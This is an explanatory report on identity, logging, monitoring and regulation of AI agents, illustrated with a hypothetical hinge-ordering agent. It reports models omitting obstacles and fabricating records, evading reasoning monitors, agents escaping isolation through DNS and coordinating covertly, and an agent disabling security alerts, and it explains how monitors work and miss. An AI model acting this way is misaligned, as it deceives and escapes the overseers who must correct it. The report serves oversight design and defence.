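On February 5, 2026, NIST published a proposal to work on these problems. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) describe a possible demonstration project at the agency's cybersecurity centre and ask companies and other interested parties what the project should cover. The document is a concept paper, so it sets no requirements.

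Its questions cover how companies use agents and how they should identify them, check their credentials, limit and delegate their authority, and log their actions. The last group covers prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Some questions have no settled answer. Should an agent's identity be fixed, or change with the task? How can a company grant least privilege when it cannot fully predict what the agent will need? How can it tie an agent's action to a human approval so that nobody can later deny either?

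The paper suggests three use cases: agents that help office staff with work such as calendars and policy documents, agents that analyse security information, and agents that develop and deploy software. It leaves out agents from untrusted outside sources for now. The furniture company could therefore use the eventual guidance for its own agent, but the guidance would not yet cover a supplier that receives orders from strangers' agents.

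Booth and colleagues propose building on existing standards. Besides OAuth, SPIFFE and MCP, they list OpenID Connect, which confirms who has signed in; SCIM, which creates and removes accounts across many systems; and Next Generation Access Control, which can change access rules in response to events. They also plan to apply NIST's own guidelines, including those on protecting tokens from theft and misuse, which NIST (2026) finalised in September.

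The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a conference session held in November. *Back to the Future* drew on those comments, and the problems it describes are mostly old: shared passwords, keys that never expire, and accounts with too much access. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) followed in October with ten principles. According to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should have an identity distinct from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it should not be able to alter the record of its actions. NIST acknowledges that current technology does not fully meet every tenet.

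NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* project is still at the planning stage. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term federal agencies have had to use for AI since a September 2026 executive order.) The project page lists its status as "Soliciting Comments", and NIST invites feedback on a rolling basis. NIST has released a summary of the comments and plans to finish with a practice guide based on systems it builds in its laboratory.

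A broader programme, the AI Agent Standards Initiative, runs alongside the project. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched it on February 17, 2026 (NIST, *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*). It supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity.

The centre also asked for comments on agent security. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) found wide support in those filings for giving each agent its own verifiable identity, including from Okta, Twilio, GoDaddy and Cloudflare. Okta and GoDaddy may well be right, but they also have a commercial interest in the idea. Okta sells identity management, and GoDaddy, which sells internet domain names, proposed a naming service for agents anchored in domains.

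### Registries and the agents they miss

A token identifies the agent to other software, but to find a person who can switch the agent off, the company needs a registry, a central list of its agents. Help Net Security's *How to use NIST and ISO frameworks to govern AI agents* (2026) recommends that each agent have a defined owner, a purpose, limited access rights and a planned end. The purchasing agent's entry might list the head of purchasing as the owner, ordering supplies as the purpose, and the mailbox, vendor register and ordering system as the access, with a review due in six months. Temporary agents would expire automatically.

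Singapore's Cyber Security Agency included a registry of trusted agents in its October 2025 guidance, according to Otsuka and colleagues. South describes a draft extension to SCIM that would give agents their own entries, with owners and group memberships, so that an IT department could add and remove them much as it does with staff accounts.

An agent registry covers only the agents that someone has entered. A buyer who builds an ordering agent on his laptop and gives it his own login creates no new account for the IT department to find. The company could compare the registry with the tokens that its authorization server issues, but that would not reveal this agent either, because every system identifies it as the buyer. NIST's staff note that agents running on employees' own machines make a central registry hard to maintain.

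Automatic registration can produce a long but unhelpful list of clients. Some MCP servers let any program register itself and receive credentials. South warns that this produces large numbers of anonymous clients with no link to a responsible person or organisation.

Agents also arrive inside software the company has already bought. If an accounting package gains an agent in an update and the agent uses the package's existing account, the company may never make a decision that would prompt a new entry. The access listed for known agents also goes out of date. *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here*, by Kovalsky of the security vendor Netskope, describes how an agent gains the rights of each system someone connects it to, until nobody can account for everything it can reach.

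Other agents have a registered owner who no longer oversees them. If the head of purchasing moves to the sales department, the registry still gives her name, but she no longer reads the agent's reports and may have lost the right to change it. It is easier to catch when an owner leaves the company, provided that the personnel system triggers a check for agents registered to that person. The company then has to transfer the agent to a new owner or retire it. South argues that the company must delete a retired agent's identity and permissions in every connected system, not just revoke its current credentials. Otherwise someone could later revive the account.

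Figures on the scale of the problem are patchy. TechTarget's *Identity security for AI agents* reports that Omdia asked 400 security leaders how many separate agent projects or deployments they were involved in. The reported figure was 22, or 16 at companies with fewer than 1,000 employees, and each project could involve many agents. Omdia and TechTarget belong to the same company, and Omdia sells research to the technology industry.

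Otsuka and colleagues cite figures from another publication showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities and 45.6% run them on shared API keys. They don't describe that publication's sample or sponsor, so the figures can't support the precision their decimal places imply. They also cite an analysis of 27 million non-human identities that found 144 for every human one, but that category includes ordinary service accounts and keys as well as agents.

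IBM's 2025 research, cited by Help Net Security, found that organisations with a lot of unapproved AI use paid $670,000 more per data breach on average. IBM has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells security products, and companies that lose track of their AI may also be careless in other ways that make breaches more expensive. None of these figures shows how many agents lack an owner, which is the number an operator would most want.

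### Personal, shared and vendor-owned agents

How easily the company can keep track of an agent depends on whom the agent serves and who runs it.

| | Personal agent | Shared agent | Vendor-owned agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works for | One employee | A team | The customer, from the vendor's systems |
| Usual source of its rights | The employee's own rights | An account of its own | A token that the customer gave the vendor |
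| Typical gap in the log | Whether the person or the agent acted | Which team member asked | What happened inside the vendor's systems |
| Likely to lose its owner when | The employee leaves | The named owner changes jobs | The contract ends but the token still works |

The two-party token suits the personal agent best, since there is only one user to identify. A shared agent in the purchasing team's chat channel takes requests from the trainee and the head of purchasing in the same conversation, and South found no widely used protocol for that situation. Limiting the agent to the requester's rights doesn't fully solve the problem, because everyone in the channel can read the reply. If the head of purchasing asks about a confidential contract, the trainee sees the answer.

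A customer using a vendor-owned agent depends on the vendor to protect the agent's token. In August 2025, attackers stole tokens belonging to Drift, an AI sales chat agent made by Salesloft, and used them to take data from more than 700 organisations. Kovalsky blames access broader than any single task required. The tokens were genuine, so a customer that checked only whether they belonged to Drift would have let the attackers in. The furniture company can register such an agent and appoint an employee to answer for the contract, but that employee can only cut off the agent's access and cannot repair the agent.

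Suppose, finally, that the purchasing agent has its own identity, a valid token and an up-to-date registry entry, and that 20,000 hinges arrive instead of 2,000. The company can find out within minutes that this agent placed the order for this buyer, and that the head of purchasing owns the agent. The buyer may have typed an extra zero, or the model may have added it. The token would look the same in both cases, and it doesn't show who should pay for the extra 18,000 hinges.

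## Engineering controls: seeing what an agent does

To find out whether the buyer or the agent added a zero to the hinge order, the furniture company needs a record of what each of them wrote.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) provides the usual way of dividing up this problem. It defines visibility as information about who uses agents, and where, why and how they use them, and it assesses three measures for getting that information. An agent identifier shows another party that it is dealing with an agent, and sometimes which one. Real-time monitoring examines actions as they happen so that a person or program can step in. Activity logs keep some of the agent's inputs and outputs for later study.

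The paper is for regulators and the public as much as for companies. If people report a financial scam run by an agent, a regulator could match the identifier on the payments to a record of the agent's user and maker, then ask the company running the agent to investigate. Chan and colleagues do not recommend immediate adoption, because they want more research on the downsides.

All three measures are in use in 2026, though unevenly. Software for building agents commonly logs their actions, and the largest developers monitor their own agents and some of their customers'. Most agents still don't identify themselves to outsiders by default.

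### Who sees what

Chan and colleagues assign most of the work to the "deployer", the company that runs an agent or its model as a service, because it already handles the inputs and outputs. If the furniture company bought its purchasing agent as a finished service, the vendor would be the deployer and the furniture company would be a user. The table assumes instead that the furniture company runs its own harness and calls a developer's model over the internet.

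| | Identifier | Real-time monitoring | Activity log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own name, if it signs the agent's requests | Text that passes through the model, unless a privacy agreement limits this | Model calls, for as long as it keeps them |
| Operator | Which of its agents made a request | Every tool call that goes through the harness | The whole trace, plus the logs of its own systems |
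| User | Usually a notice in the product | Approval prompts and notices of blocked actions | The conversation and whatever else the product displays |
| Outside party | Whatever the agent declares or signs | Requests that reach its own systems | Its own record of those requests |

The supplier sees the least of what the agent does, and the identifier is the only measure that could help much. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agents, found no documentation that 21 of them identify themselves as AI by default. Only seven published stable names and network addresses that a website could check. One product, BrowserUse, advertised that its agent browses "like a human" and gets past systems that block bots. Makers of business agents generally left disclosure to their customers, so the furniture company shouldn't assume that its agent identifies itself as AI.

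A program normally identifies itself to a website with a short text label that any other program can copy. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes extra labels for the agent's name, the user it represents and its purpose, which agents would sign to prevent impersonation. At the time of the index, ChatGPT Agent was the only one of the 30 agents that signed its requests. *Verify an AI Agent*, a practitioner's guide last reviewed in August 2026, reports that Cloudflare, Anthropic and OpenAI have since put signed requests into production.

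*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a draft internet standard by engineers at Cloudflare and Google, describes how agents can sign their requests to websites. The agent's provider publishes a public key at a web address. The agent signs each request with the matching private key and includes the address, and the website fetches the public key and checks the signature. A valid signature proves that the signer holds a private key matching one published at that address. It doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. An agent with a bad reputation can also move to a new address. The draft is meant for honest agents that want websites to recognise them.

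The minimum signature ties the request to the supplier's website and an expiry time, but it doesn't cover the order itself. Someone who captured the request could reuse the signature on that site until it expired. Signing the contents is optional because most automated traffic only fetches pages. Unless the purchasing agent also signs a digest of the contents, the supplier can't use the signature to prove whether the order was for 2,000 hinges or 20,000.

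### A trace of the hinge order

The operator's own trace is much more informative. This one has invented details.

| Time | What the trace records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 9:02:11 | The buyer asks for 2,000 cabinet hinges by the end of the month | Whether the company still makes the cabinet |
| 9:02:14 | A mailbox search for hinge quotes returns three emails | Quotes that came by telephone |
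| 9:02:19 | A register lookup returns vendor 417, approved | Who approved the vendor, and on what grounds |
| 9:02:25 | The model's reasoning: vendor 417 is cheapest and can deliver on time | Whether this is why it picked vendor 417 |
| 9:02:26 | A call to create an order: vendor 417, quantity 2,000, $3,800 | The unit in which the supplier counts |
| 9:02:28 | The ordering system returns an order number | What the supplier's system did with the order |
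| 9:02:31 | A message tells the buyer that 2,000 hinges are on the way | Whether that is true |

The buyer's request and the order both give 2,000, so the quantity did not change between them. The supplier's sales system counts hinges in boxes of ten, and the warehouse shipped 2,000 boxes, or 20,000 hinges. The trace ends with an order number and a positive message, and the company learns the rest only by asking the supplier. Chan and colleagues note more generally that the operator of a tool may know more about the tool's effects, while whoever runs the agent knows more about how the tool changed the agent's behaviour.

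A trace also records only what passes through the harness. If an agent runs a script that emails forty suppliers, the trace may show that the script started but include none of the emails. If the agent hands part of the job to a second agent, the second agent's steps may be in a different trace or in none. Chan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no method existed for determining when one agent had created another.

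In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents coordinated through an unexpected route, a message board they had improvised inside a system for storing software packages, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language account of the company's monitoring. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes how OpenAI now compares agents' transcripts with network logs and other outside evidence for sensitive work. The furniture company could do a modest version of this by matching the trace against the logs of its mail server and ordering system. An order with no matching tool call would mean that the agent, or someone using its credentials, had reached the ordering system another way. The comparison works only if the agent can't edit either record.

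### Trace formats

Traces are easier to compare if every product records them in the same form. The main attempt at a common format comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets conventions for recording what software does. Its traces are made up of spans, each recording one operation, such as a model call or a tool call. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends naming the span for a model call after the operation and the model, so a change of model would show up in the trace even if the agent's name stayed the same.

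The format has grown quickly. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, one version added details of tool calls and the next added calls through the Model Context Protocol, with reasoning tokens and multi-step workflows added later. An earlier design recorded every message as a separate event, and long conversations produced so many events that people struggled to search them.

OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI are also unfinished. The project moved them into a separate repository in June 2026, which had made no official release by August 21, according to Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, published by the AI software vendor TrueFoundry. Field names are still changing. Version 1.37 renamed the field that identifies the model's provider, so a saved search for the old name would miss newer traces. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*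 tells makers of existing tools not to switch versions by default. This avoids sudden breakage but means that two products in one company may label the same fact differently.

Operators using a shared format still have to decide how much to record. A span could hold the full text of a supplier's email or only the fact that the agent opened it, but that fact alone would be of little use to someone investigating a hidden instruction in the email.

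### Why the agent's explanation is weak evidence

The entry at 9:02:25 may not give the actual reason for the agent's choice. The model generated that explanation in the same way as it generated the order, and nothing guarantees that the explanation caused the order. The model may have favoured vendor 417 because its email came first in the search results, and still have written a sensible sentence about price. An explanation that the buyer requests a week later is even weaker evidence, because the model composes it from whatever text it then receives, without access to the computation that produced the order.

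Models also leave things out. OpenAI's system card for its GPT-6.2 models, quoted in the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that they were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when describing their work. In some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes cases in which models fabricated replacement records without telling the user. These findings don't measure how often a stated reason is the real one, but they are enough to show that operators shouldn't treat an agent's own report as a record of events.

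Training can make the problem worse, because a model that earns a lower reward whenever its reasoning reveals misconduct may learn to hide the misconduct instead of giving it up. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI has observed this. OpenAI therefore leaves the reward unchanged when a monitor flags a training sample.

Reasoning text is still worth keeping. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) points out that a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that doesn't. An admission in the reasoning text is therefore a good lead, even though a clean explanation proves very little about what the model did.

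To test a stated reason, the company can change the facts and run the task again. If it swaps the prices in two of the quotes and the agent still repeatedly picks vendor 417, price was probably not the reason. OpenAI uses a related method to compare models. It restarts recorded tasks from the same point and has another model simulate the tools' replies. OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in those replies can show the tested model that the setting is artificial, which may change how it behaves.

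### Monitoring by a second model

Since agents act faster than people can read, the monitor is usually another model. One example is the automatic reviewer in Claude Code, which receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own messages or the results that tools return. Anthropic withholds the agent's messages so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had already approved something. It withholds the results because they may contain hostile instructions.

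When Anthropic included both, the reviewer did worse on cases where agents overstepped their instructions. A version that read only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Under the chosen design, if an agent cancels a job by its number, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

Delegation needs separate monitoring because when one agent gives another a task, the instruction appears to the second agent as if a user had written it. A monitor that watches only the second agent would therefore classify everything as authorised. Anthropic checks the task when the first agent hands it over, and checks the second agent's full history before the results go back to the first agent.

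Anthropic's reviewer blocks actions before they happen. OpenAI's internal system mostly raises alarms afterwards, in four stages that become more expensive as they go:

1. Small classifiers look for suspicious patterns in the model's internal activity. A random 5% of what they pass goes to the next stage anyway.
2. A model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use.
3. An investigating agent reconstructs the events and can run code to examine the evidence.
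4. For sensitive work, an automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs and decides whether to alert a person.

OpenAI says this system detected a live breach in September 2026. A model in training reached the internet from a supposedly isolated environment through DNS queries, which computers normally use to look up web addresses. The system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI has also replayed the Hugging Face attack through its monitors, which raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the first escape. The monitors had not been running during the real attack, and the replay tested them on an incident the company already knew about.

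An operator can copy only part of this. The first stage requires access to the model's internals, which a customer renting the model over the internet doesn't have. OpenAI runs an adapted version for some customers' use of its most capable models. It can pause a conversation, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams, but flagged cases don't routinely go to OpenAI's staff. According to Diario TI, it covers requests with tools on one of OpenAI's programming interfaces but not Chat Completions, an alternative interface. An operator would have to check which interface its harness uses before relying on the monitor.

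### A thousand alarms for ten harmful actions

Suppose that a large operator's agents take a million actions a day and ten of these are harmful. Its monitor catches 95% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones, which sounds excellent. On an average day it produces:

- real cases: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- false alarms: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Nine or ten of the roughly 1,010 alarms are therefore real cases, which is fewer than one in a hundred. Reviewing them all at five minutes each takes 84 hours, the daily work of more than ten people.

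In general, if *p* is the share of actions that are harmful, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the chance that an alarm is real is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

When *p* is tiny, the share of alarms that are real depends mostly on *f*. Perfect detection would find one more harmful action every two days. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would leave about 110 alarms a day, still including the nine or ten real cases.

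Real monitors have worse rates than these. If the Claude Code reviewer's measured rates (0.4% false alarms and 17% misses) held for this operator, it would raise about 4,000 false alarms a day and catch roughly eight of the ten harmful actions. Anthropic reached the 0.4% by running two checks. A fast first filter wrongly flags 8.5% of ordinary actions, and a slower check with written reasoning clears most of them. The slower check also clears some dangerous actions, so misses rise from 6.6% after the first filter to 17% after both.

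The effect of a false alarm depends on what it triggers. In Claude Code, a false alarm causes a delay of seconds, because a blocked agent usually tries another way and Anthropic involves the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Waking an engineer is much more disruptive, and Diario TI reports that false alarms prevent OpenAI from paging staff around the clock for all its workloads. OpenAI pages staff at any hour only for its most advanced training runs. It holds other pages until office hours and has switched off paging for internal use of Codex, its coding agent.

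A small operator gets fewer alarms, but the ratio of false to real ones is the same. With 500 actions a day and the rates in the first calculation, the furniture company would get one false alarm every two days and one harmful action about every 200 days. The head of purchasing would dismiss roughly a hundred false alarms for each real one, and might reasonably have stopped reading them before a real one arrived.

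The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because it treats every action separately. When an agent goes wrong, it often does several odd things in one run, and an investigator who reads the whole run can consider them together.

Misses are harder to count than false alarms because nobody looks at actions that raise no alarm. Reviewing a random 5% of those actions, as OpenAI does after its first stage, finds misses only slowly. In the million-action example, the monitor misses one harmful action every two days, so the sample would include one about every 40 days, and the reviewer would still have to recognise it.

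### Privacy and gatekeepers

Most of what an operator records about its agent is also about people. The hinge trace contains a buyer's request, three suppliers' prices and whatever else was in their emails. Chan and colleagues argue that if agents take over a wide range of human activities, information about the agents will be almost equivalent to information about their users. It would also be easier to collect, because much of it passes through a few companies. Those companies, or governments with power over them, could use it for surveillance.

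Their main reply is to collect and share less. An operator can keep detailed logs for payments and only counts for calendar entries. A regulator can receive totals or records without names, and can be required to show a compelling need before seeing an identifiable person's log. Real-time monitoring doesn't require storage, since a filter can check an action and then discard the text.

Each of these replies reduces visibility. If a monitor keeps no records, nobody can use it to reconstruct the hinge order later, and some harms take months to notice. A hiring agent's bias, for example, might appear only across hundreds of decisions. When OpenAI monitors customers, it honours promises to retain no data, which can leave the monitor with less context to judge from. Such promises have also had limits. Google's "no-logging" option still kept logs for 72 hours when Chan and colleagues wrote.

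The other objection concerns power. Someone who runs an agent on their own computer escapes the deployer's monitoring, so Chan and colleagues consider asking cloud providers to look for large deployments, and asking banks and other services to turn away agents without an approved identifier. A few companies dominate cloud computing, so monitoring their customers would mean monitoring much of society. If important services admitted only agents from certified companies, users would have to accept those companies' terms, however intrusive, and might have to use an agent that works badly in their language.

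Chan and colleagues suggest voluntary standards, free certification for independent agents, and identifiers only for risky services, such as those that handle dangerous chemicals. Signed web requests partly fit these suggestions, because anyone with a web address can publish a key without asking permission. But each website decides which addresses to admit, and may well admit only well-known ones. Chan and colleagues also acknowledge that voluntary standards do nothing about people who want to hide.

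### After the alarm

A monitor that flags the hinge order at 9:02:40 is twelve seconds too late to stop the ordering system from accepting it. Someone then has to read the alarm, have the right to cancel the order and know whom to call. Chan warns in a blog post, also called *Visibility into AI Agents*, that information reduces risk only if people have a process for acting on it, and that agents will produce a great deal of information. The people an agent harms may have no such process. For example, the supplier could see in its own log what the purchasing agent did, but it can't switch the agent off.

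Even a complete record may not show whether an action was acceptable. OpenAI describes an agent that a user had told not to send Slack messages. The agent took this to include automated notifications and disabled security alerts. A log can record both the instruction and the action, but to call the action a violation, someone has to decide what the user meant and whether the user was entitled to turn off security alerts.

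The furniture company would have the same problem with two $3,800 orders in one day if nobody had written down whether the $5,000 limit applied to each order or to the day's total.

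## Policy: laws and company rules

The furniture company has to decide whether the $5,000 limit applies to each order or to the day's total. The ordering system can enforce either version, and a trace can show whether the agent kept to it, but choosing between them is a policy decision. If the company doesn't decide, an administrator will make the choice unintentionally when configuring the system.

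### The case for starting with policy

Suppose the personnel department wants the same agent to rank applicants for warehouse jobs. The IT department could set this up well, with a separate identity, a token that only allows reading applications and writing a ranking, and a full trace of every run, without anyone asking whether software should rank applicants. An access system checks each request against permissions already granted, so it can't detect that a permission should not have been granted.

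Legislatures have banned some uses of AI outright. Since December 2, 2026, EU law has prohibited anyone from using AI to make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's consent. Restricting the permissions of an agent built for this purpose would not make it acceptable.

Where a use is lawful, someone has to decide how many mistakes to accept. Testing might show that the purchasing agent gets one order in 200 wrong and that each mistake costs $300 on average. The company can weigh that $1.50 per order against the cost of a buyer's time, because it pays for both. If a hiring agent wrongly rejects one applicant in 200, the company still saves staff time, but the applicant loses the job. The best reason to have laws as well as company rules is that a company setting its own limit on errors will probably accept too many when they hurt other people.

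Applicants may also want to know that software ranked them and to reach a person who can reconsider the ranking, but permission settings don't give them a right to either. A kill switch also doesn't oblige anyone to use it, so someone needs both the authority and the duty to stop the agent.

Supporters of policy can accept that software should enforce many of these rules. But they want the company to decide first what the agent is for, how much risk is acceptable and who is responsible. Otherwise the agent gets whatever permissions are easiest to grant, as the purchasing agent did.

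### When the EU AI Act reaches an agent

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems mainly by how risky their use is and has no separate category for agents. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the Act's existing definitions cover agents, though the Commission calls its thinking "only preliminary".

The Act's record-keeping, human oversight and deployer duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment under EU product law, or because its intended purpose is listed in Annex III, which includes recruitment and credit assessment.

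*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classifies an agent that screens CVs as high-risk. An agent that reads invoices, checks them against purchase orders and triggers payments is not high-risk unless it assesses creditworthiness, even though both agents might use the same model and harness. The paper therefore advises providers to start by listing the agent's external actions, its data, the systems it connects to and the people it affects, and to focus less on its technical design.

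The purchasing agent is not high-risk, because buying hinges is not on the list. The ranking agent is high-risk, and would still be if a person approved each ranking. As the law firm Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* explains, the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

A product's intended purpose depends largely on how its maker describes it. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a product is high-risk if its maker presents it as suitable for almost anything without consistently excluding high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the sales material shows the product ranking job applicants. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act.

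An operator can also make an ordinary system high-risk by changing its use. If the furniture company bought a product intended only for purchasing and then used it to rank applicants, as the personnel department proposed, it could take on the legal duties of a provider as well as those of a deployer. The change may therefore bring a much larger legal burden than the extra permissions suggest.

### Articles 12, 14 and 26

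In the Commission's online edition of the Act, Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, detect "substantial modifications" to the system and monitor how it operates. For most systems, the article does not list what each entry must contain. A log of only the ranking agent's final scores would probably fall short, because it would not show that the agent had started using a new tool.

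Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs, with measures that match its risk and autonomy. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it in a safe state. The ranking agent can halt safely between two applications but not after sending half the rejection letters, so the designers have to work out in advance where it can stop.

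The same article requires the provider to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Awareness may not help much, since Anthropic's paid testers rarely refused a dangerous command late in a session.

Article 26 sets out the duties of deployers, the Act's term for operators. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A deployer that has reason to think the system presents a risk must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, and suspend use. It must also keep the system logs under its control for at least six months, but these may leave out much of what a vendor-owned agent does.

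The article also requires an employer to inform workers and their representatives before it subjects the workers to a high-risk system at work. A company that uses an Annex III system to make or help make decisions about people must tell those people that it is doing so. The warehouse applicants would therefore learn that an agent had helped to rank them.

### The dates after the 2026 amendment

None of these three articles applies yet. They were due to apply on August 2, 2026 to the uses in Annex III, and a year later to systems covered by product law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, moved those dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, citing the late arrival of technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

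A high-risk system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt from the rules until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. Whether an agent stays exempt will depend largely on whether a new underlying model counts as a significant change. If it does, a maker could have a reason to keep selling an agent with an old model.

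Some EU rules already apply to the hinge order. The amended Act requires the furniture company to take measures to support AI literacy among staff who use the agent, a weaker duty than the original one to ensure it. Since August 2, 2026, transparency rules have applied to agents intended to interact with people, which could include one that writes to suppliers' sales staff. Nannini and colleagues say that EU data protection law covers personal data about vendors and employees. They say an agent that reads an inbox to draft replies also falls under rules on the confidentiality of communications.

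### Singapore's framework

IMDA's framework for agentic AI applies to the hinge order regardless of its risk category, because it covers every organisation that deploys agents in Singapore, whether it builds or buys them. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

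Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists the framework's four parts: bounding risks, human accountability, technical controls and user responsibility.

To limit the risks, the furniture company would decide before launch which tools and data the agent needs and what it may do without a person's approval. For example, the company would remove the agent's right to edit the vendor register and let it place only small orders on its own.

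For human accountability, the company would name the people responsible for the agent and set the points at which one of them must approve an action. It would also agree with the product's maker on who is responsible for what, such as who investigates a faulty order. The technical controls would include testing the agent before launch, restricting it to approved services and monitoring it after launch.

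Users also have responsibilities. Organisations should tell them what these are, what the agent can do and what data it can access, according to *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, by the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners. The trainee buyer, for example, should know that the agent places real orders and that he has to check the quantity.

IMDA launched the framework on January 22, 2026 and had updated it by May 20. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the new version adds case studies and covers multi-agent systems, third-party agents and automation bias. A voluntary framework can be revised quickly as the technology changes, whereas the EU needed new legislation to move a date. But companies can ignore the parts they find inconvenient.

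The table applies the AI Act to the ranking agent and Singapore's framework to the purchasing agent.

| | AI Act: ranking applicants | Singapore's framework: buying hinges |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Use the agent as the provider's instructions describe | Restrict its tools, data and order size before launch |
| People | Assign trained overseers who can override or stop it | Name responsible staff and set approval points |
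| Technical measures | Log events automatically and keep the logs for six months or more | Test before launch and monitor afterwards |
| Information | Tell workers and applicants about the system | Tell buyers what the agent can do and see |
| Force | Law, with penalties, from December 2027 | Voluntary |

### Guidance from cybersecurity agencies

The Australian Signals Directorate and its five counterparts published their joint guidance on May 1, 2026. Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes it as the first guidance on agentic AI from the cybersecurity agencies of the countries in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. The guidance deals mainly with security and less with whether a use is fair to the people it affects.

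Its most useful advice for a company policy is about how quickly to adopt agents. According to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI* (2026), the agencies recommend building in security controls from the outset and starting with lower-risk tasks. The furniture company might have the agent only draft orders for the first month, then let it place orders of up to $500, and raise the limit to $5,000 once the buyers have seen how it behaves. The policy would have to state what the agent must achieve before each step, or the limit will rise just because nobody has complained.

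### Company rules on use, approval and escalation

Public rules leave most of the detail to the operator. In February 2026 the Dutch data protection authority warned that organisations remain fully accountable for the security and data protection risks of the agents they deploy, according to Nannini and colleagues. The furniture company therefore needs its own rules on what agents may do, who approves them and what happens when one misbehaves.

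A rule on use might allow agents to buy supplies, forbid them to rank job applicants, and require a fresh request for anything else. For an approval, the company could proceed as follows:

1. The head of purchasing describes the agent's purpose, tools and data, the people it affects and the worst mistake it could plausibly make.
2. A lawyer checks whether the purpose brings any special legal duties.
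3. The security team compares the requested access with what the task needs.
4. A manager outside the purchasing department approves or refuses the request, sets the spending limit and gives the approval an end date.

A manager from another department has less to gain from the agent and may find it easier to refuse approval. But a six-week approval process for every agent encourages buyers to build their own on a laptop. A company could approve within a day any agent that only reads public price lists, and save the full process for agents that spend money or handle personal data.

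The "rule of 2" is one way to sort requests. Nannini and colleagues report that Spain's data protection authority has adopted it. Under the rule, an agent should not do all three of the following without human oversight: process untrusted input, access sensitive data and take autonomous action affecting individuals. The rule comes from security research on hidden instructions. An agent that does all three can read a malicious email, find something confidential and act on it.

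The purchasing agent reads emails from strangers and can see confidential quotes. Whether it has the third property depends on the rule's wording. An order to a large supplier may not affect any individual, but Meta's earlier version of the rule refers to "changing state", which covers every order. Under that version, the company would have to provide some human oversight of orders below $5,000 or remove the agent's access to the confidential quotes.

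Escalation rules set out what happens when something looks wrong. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that companies often offer an organisation chart as proof of oversight. It recommends a named reviewer, defined authority, a trigger for stepping in, an escalation route and a record of what happened. At the furniture company, an order to a new vendor could trigger a call to the head of purchasing, who has the authority to cancel the order or switch off the agent. If she does not answer within an hour, the call goes to a deputy with the same powers.

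### Approving a system that keeps changing

Suppose the company approves the purchasing agent in March. By September, the product's maker has replaced the model, an administrator has connected the shared drive and the buyers have edited the instructions twice. The agent has also stopped comparing quotes because its memory now includes a note that vendor 417 is usually cheapest. Nobody thought any of these changes created a new system, and the March approval is still on file. The objection to policy is that an outdated approval like this can be worse than none, because people rely on it.

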